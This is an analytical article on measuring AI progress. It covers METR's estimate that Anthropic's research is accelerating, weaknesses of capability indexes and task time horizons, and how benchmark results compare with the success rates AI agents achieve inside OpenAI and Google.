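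METR used the AECI in its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked with the company from August to October 2026, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews. They fitted one line to AECI scores from before October 2025 and another to later scores. The second line was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

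Part of the increase comes from unreleased models. Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it added newer internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. An outsider with access only to public models would have less evidence of an acceleration.

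Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists how the estimate changes with the analysis:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025 ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 may be a third reason, because it would make the industry's earlier trend steeper than Anthropic's and so leave less of an increase after October 2025.

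The ratio is sensitive to the earlier rate, which is its denominator. If the index showed Anthropic's models improving by 10 points a year before October 2025 but the true rate was 12.5, a later rate of 19 would be 1.5 times the earlier one instead of 1.9. METR acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

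The confidence interval reflects scatter in the scores, not doubt about the scale. Changing the units or zero point of the AECI leaves the ratio at 1.9, because both slopes change by the same factor. But if each point above the October 2025 level represented half as much capability as each point below it, the ratio would fall to 0.95 and there would be no acceleration. If each represented twice as much, the ratio would be 3.8. More scores on the same scale would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how much capability each point represents.

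METR also used evidence other than the index. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research. It gave very little weight to staff surveys, in which employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the evidence could help other developers speed up, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

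These estimates affect how Anthropic applies its safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a threshold depends on how much progress has sped up, whether a developer has reached it can depend on a disputed scale.

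### Relying only on the ranking

The ranking of the models depends less on the choice of curve than the gaps between their scores do, but it still depends on which benchmarks are included. Suppose model X scores 150 in mathematics and 140 in coding, while Y scores 142 and 150. With equal weights, Y leads by 146 to 145. If mathematics makes up two-thirds of the tests, X leads by two points. Only a model that scores higher on everything keeps its lead under any weighting. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can have a low index even if it is very capable in its own field.

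Some statements about time also depend only on how the index ranks models. If a company's best model in June matches the score the leading model reached the previous October, the company is eight months behind on that index. Stretching any part of the scale would change both scores by the same amount, so the lag would still be eight months. The date when a developer first overtakes a rival wouldn't change either.

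METR's conclusion that Anthropic made about two years of historical progress in one year depends on a further assumption, that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress beyond the old data as within it. By October 2026 the company's models scored above anything on the earlier trend, so METR had to extend the old line to work out when it would have reached the same score.

Ranks alone also cannot measure the speed of progress. If a company replaces one large release with ten small upgrades that reach the same final level, the newest model climbs ten places instead of one. Lewis found that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of scores. A smooth upward trend in the scores is therefore weak evidence that equal steps represent equal gains in capability.

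## Time horizons: from timed software tasks to real work

A point on a capability index has no meaning outside the index. METR uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The hours in a 12-hour horizon are human working time, so they describe the model's ability only indirectly. The time horizon is therefore another measure that researchers calibrate on one system, people, and apply to another, the model.

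### How METR computes a horizon

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a program can score the answers. The original suite had 170 tasks, according to Nathan Witkin's critique, *Against the METR graph*. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 were programming tasks taking one minute to about 30 hours, and seven were AI research problems taking at least eight hours.

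METR hires programmers to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and records how often the model succeeds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time. METR's method uses the same curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index but, unlike the index, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. This assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

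Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers fix the curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β is ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58 with natural logarithms. The rest of the curve follows:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
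|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

The curve is shallow, so a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in the horizon. Doubling the length of a task reduces the model's odds of success by only a third. The model's 80% horizon is one-eleventh of its 50% horizon. For the earlier models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

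The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar for software anyone has to rely on (*Misplaced panic over AI progress*). He would like to see results at 95% or 99%. The table suggests that time horizons at those rates would be very short, but its top rows are extrapolations, and a few faulty tasks in the suite would be enough to change them completely.

### The trend up to November 2026

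The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which raises yearly growth from 3.3-fold to tenfold. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

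Horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can spare a month. METR (2026) expanded the suite in January 2026 to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The new version roughly halved the upper margin of error for Opus 4.5. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to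 February, already describes the suite as nearly saturated, so the newest models fall in the range where the scale has the least human data.

Using a time horizon to judge AI at work assumes that the horizon carries over from hired testers to people who know the code, from automatically scored tasks to real ones, and from software to other fields. There is some evidence on each assumption.

### Hired testers and people who know the code

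Someone who has worked on a program for years can fix in minutes a fault that would take a newcomer hours. METR's testers are skilled newcomers. METR has compared them with its own staff and recognises that an expert in a particular field is often much faster. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the estimated gap as up to tenfold.

If experts were ten times as fast as the testers on every task, a horizon of 27 tester-hours would be 2.7 expert-hours. This would change only k in the formula C = k · P^a, so the doubling time would stay the same. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach 27 expert-hours a year later.

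The gap might instead grow with the length of the task, because long tasks depend more on knowing how a system fits together. Suppose an expert takes t^0.8 minutes for a task that takes a tester t minutes. Both would need one minute for the shortest tasks, but the expert would need only about 6 hours for the 27-hour task. Measured in expert time, the horizon would then double every 4.5 months instead of every 3.6, because each doubling in tester time would multiply expert time by only about 1.74.

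METR has also studied experts more directly, in a randomised trial where AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. According to Lee's figures, the best time horizons around then ranged from 40 minutes (o1, December 2024) to 3 hours (GPT-5, August 2025). A model that succeeded half the time at tasks that take a newcomer an hour evidently still hindered people who knew the code. METR's later data suggest that newer models do speed developers up, but METR no longer trusts the method. Some developers refused to take part or left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the true benefit was probably larger than the measured one.

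Witkin has a more basic complaint about the human times. METR recruited most of its testers through its employees' professional contacts, and the 97 programming tasks have only 286 successful attempts, about three per task. METR also paid testers by the hour, which rewards slowness.

The bonuses reduce the incentive for testers to work slowly. Testers who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time for the task, and the fastest also received the full rate times the average. For someone on $80 an hour and a task that takes five hours on average, taking an extra hour earns $80 but risks a $400 bonus. Testers who don't expect to be fastest still have an incentive to be slow. Recruiting from METR's contacts probably shortened the recorded times, since those contacts may well be quicker than ordinary programmers.

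A reanalysis from late November shows how much such errors could matter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |
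| Assume a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed attempts lengthens the horizons, because METR averages only the successes and the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short compared with those for easy tasks. Horizons would then be growing faster than METR's chart shows, but ErnestScribbler lacks the data to test this.

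Horizons depend far more on how well the human testers perform when researchers define them by comparing a model's success rate with people's. An online post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, defines the horizon as the task length at which the two success rates are equal. On METR's data, Claude Opus 4.5 gets the horizon in the title because it had more or less caught up with the testers. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as the testers on the longest tasks, the horizon would fall to 36 minutes, but the projected date for models to reach the human level would move only from early to late 2026.

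### Passing a test and doing the job

METR's original paper lists several ways its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes the list at length. A program scores every answer, so the tasks leave little room for judgement. None involves dealing with other agents. Few require the model to conserve a limited resource or penalize a single mistake, and the environment usually stays the same unless the model changes it.

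METR also rated its tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result. The figure covers models from early 2025 and earlier and doesn't account for task length. If the messier tasks also took people longer, length explains part of the low success rate.

Witkin is also concerned that models may have seen the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of programming tasks in the suite. Of those, eleven have solutions on the public internet, and another ten contain tasks that are public. Memorised answers would raise a model's success on some tasks but not others, distorting the curve in ways that are hard to correct.

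A March 2026 METR study, summarised in METR's *Notes*, provides the clearest evidence on automatic scoring. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, a model proposes fixes for real faults in open-source software, and automated tests check whether the fixes work. METR asked the software's maintainers whether they would accept changes written by recent AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests.

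Because the horizon curve is shallow, halving the success rate shortens the horizon considerably. Suppose that half of Claude Opus 4.5's passing work on METR's own tasks were also unacceptable. On its curve, the model passes 40% of tasks that take a person 9.6 hours. For 40% of its work to be acceptable, it would have to pass 80%, which it does only on tasks that take a person 27 minutes. The horizon at 40% success would therefore shrink 21-fold. There would be no horizon at 50%, because the model would have to pass every test to reach that rate.

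This probably exaggerates the loss. Maintainers also send back changes written by people, usually with comments, but the agents had no chance to revise their work. METR warns only against a naive reading of benchmark scores and notes that human feedback might make the agents more useful. The finding also comes from one benchmark, and some of the reasons for rejection, such as untidy code, may be quick to fix.

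### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

The best evidence about real work comes from companies that develop AI, because their researchers now hand much of it to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published on 18 November, estimates how often agents completed such tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
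| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the type of work. The next table combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The figures cover roughly August to mid-October, and some categories are broader than others.

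| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

With differences this large, the overall rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If researchers split their requests equally between monitoring training runs and writing code that runs models for users, agents would complete 52% of them. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of requests, the same agents would complete 66%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026), so the figures don't isolate the change in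 capability.

The shift could also have hidden some of the progress, because people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust a tool. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had submitted at least one task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If the tasks within each band also became harder, the agents improved more than the table shows.

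OpenAI's method differs from METR's at almost every step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, an earlier report with the same main title, explains that an AI classifier reads each session's records, estimates how long the task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 30 of every 100 tasks were unclear and agents completed 46% of the rest, the success rate across all tasks could be from 32% to 62%. OpenAI updated the method for the November figures.

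The success rate also depends on whether tasks completed with human help are counted. The November figures count only what agents finish alone. In the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so counting those successes would more than double the rate for that band. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in the September report that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, since the intern works under direction.

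Anthropic uses a different measure and reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026)). "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplies some of the ratings. The two companies' percentages can't be converted into each other.

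### Naam's thirtyfold gap

Naam used the companies' data to argue that time horizons greatly overstate what AI does in practice. He starts from a rule of thumb. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled for about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so for a model with index C,

h₈₀ = h_ref × 2^((C − C_ref) / 5)

where h_ref and C_ref belong to a model whose horizon METR has measured. A model ten points higher would have four times the horizon. Naam compares the resulting estimates with the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside the companies. That is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. He concludes that the converted horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

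He must have predicted about 8.8 hours for OpenAI (33 × 16 minutes) and 6.2 hours for Google (41 × 9 minutes). His chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. The two predictions are about six and three index points above that model, which is not a long extrapolation. If the true rate were four points per doubling, the 8.8 hours would become 10.7 hours, and at six points per doubling it would become 7.7 hours.

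METR's latest results suggest a somewhat smaller gap. The longest 50% horizon for a public model is 27 hours. The 80% horizon would be 5.4 hours if it is five times shorter, as in METR's original paper, or about 2.5 hours if it is 11 times shorter, as for Opus 4.5. The gap to OpenAI's 16 minutes would then be 20-fold or 9-fold.

The 16 minutes is harder to pin down. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. A curve drawn through the two October success rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the bands, happens to give the same answer without any adjustment:

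| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

Both 80% figures are far below the two-hour tasks the calculation starts from, so they depend almost entirely on the slope. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes. At 40%, it would be 2 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 1.8 and 2.4 hours in all three cases.

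Whether real-world progress looks slow also depends on the success rate used. Naam writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks predict. The table supports him, since the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. But the 50% horizon doubled in five months, not far behind METR's 3.6 months. The index implies a similar rate. The Russian report gives Epoch AI's estimate of progress as 14 points a year, which is a doubling every 4.3 months at five points per doubling.

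The two rates differ because the curve became flatter between March and October. Agents improved most on long tasks and apparently little on short ones. One possible reason is that some requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague instruction or a missing permission. These failures limit the success rate on short tasks however good the agent becomes. Naam's adjustment allows for them, but he had to estimate how common they are.

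The hours behind the 33-fold gap may also not be equivalent. METR's hours are those of a programmer new to the code. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, and a classifier that reads a researcher's session may well estimate the time that researcher would take. If so, the tenfold difference between experts and newcomers applies, and OpenAI's 16 minutes corresponds to 2.7 hours on METR's scale. Naam acknowledges this difference and points out that his gaps are larger than tenfold. Dividing them by ten leaves a factor of 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google.

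A stricter definition of success could account for the rest. With the slope from OpenAI's October data, a 3.3-fold difference in horizon corresponds to the difference between an 80% and a 64% success rate. The gap would close if OpenAI counted as failures just one in five of the results that pass METR's automatic scoring, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected about half. No one has measured any of these corrections on OpenAI's tasks, so they are only a possible explanation.

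Even taken at face value, the 33-fold gap makes OpenAI's agents sound much further behind than they are, because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. On 8.8-hour tasks, the index predicts that the agents succeed 80% of the time, while OpenAI's own data imply about 28%. That is still a serious overestimate for anyone planning to leave such tasks to an agent.

Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon doesn't give the length of task one can safely delegate, and companies' internal data are the better guide to that. His broader claim, that the charts are wrong about AI's capabilities and future growth, holds only if hours and successes mean the same thing in both sets of data. He also concludes from the internal figures that *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, overestimated real-world task lengths more than a hundredfold. That comparison has the same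 difficulties, and he acknowledges that *AI 2027* anticipated a gap between benchmark times and real ones.

### Research without a fixed answer, and other fields

METR's November update also includes work that a program cannot score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the results useful. Models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In interviews with the company, OpenAI's staff also criticised AI agents' research judgement, although one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in coming up with ideas.

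In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon as an alternative to time horizons for work that can be checked but has no fixed endpoint. Time horizons score each task as pass or fail, which discards information about partial success, and they don't specify how much a person or an agent may spend. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to achieve more than people on small budgets and less on large ones.

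METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The best later models had expenditure horizons of up to about $3,000, or 20 hours of work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. That is close to the 16-hour time horizon Marcus quotes for Claude Mythos Preview. The agreement may be partly luck, because the agents spent most of their budget on running experiments, and METR thought that even for the best models, only about 70% of the changes were good enough to add to the project.

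All of these results still come from computing tasks. Marcus points out that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do most things that take people 16 hours, and gives the counterexample of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. Some fields may not have a horizon at all. METR's method works only if success falls as tasks get longer, which did not happen on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A curve fitted to such results would be flat, so there would be no task length at which success drops to 50%.
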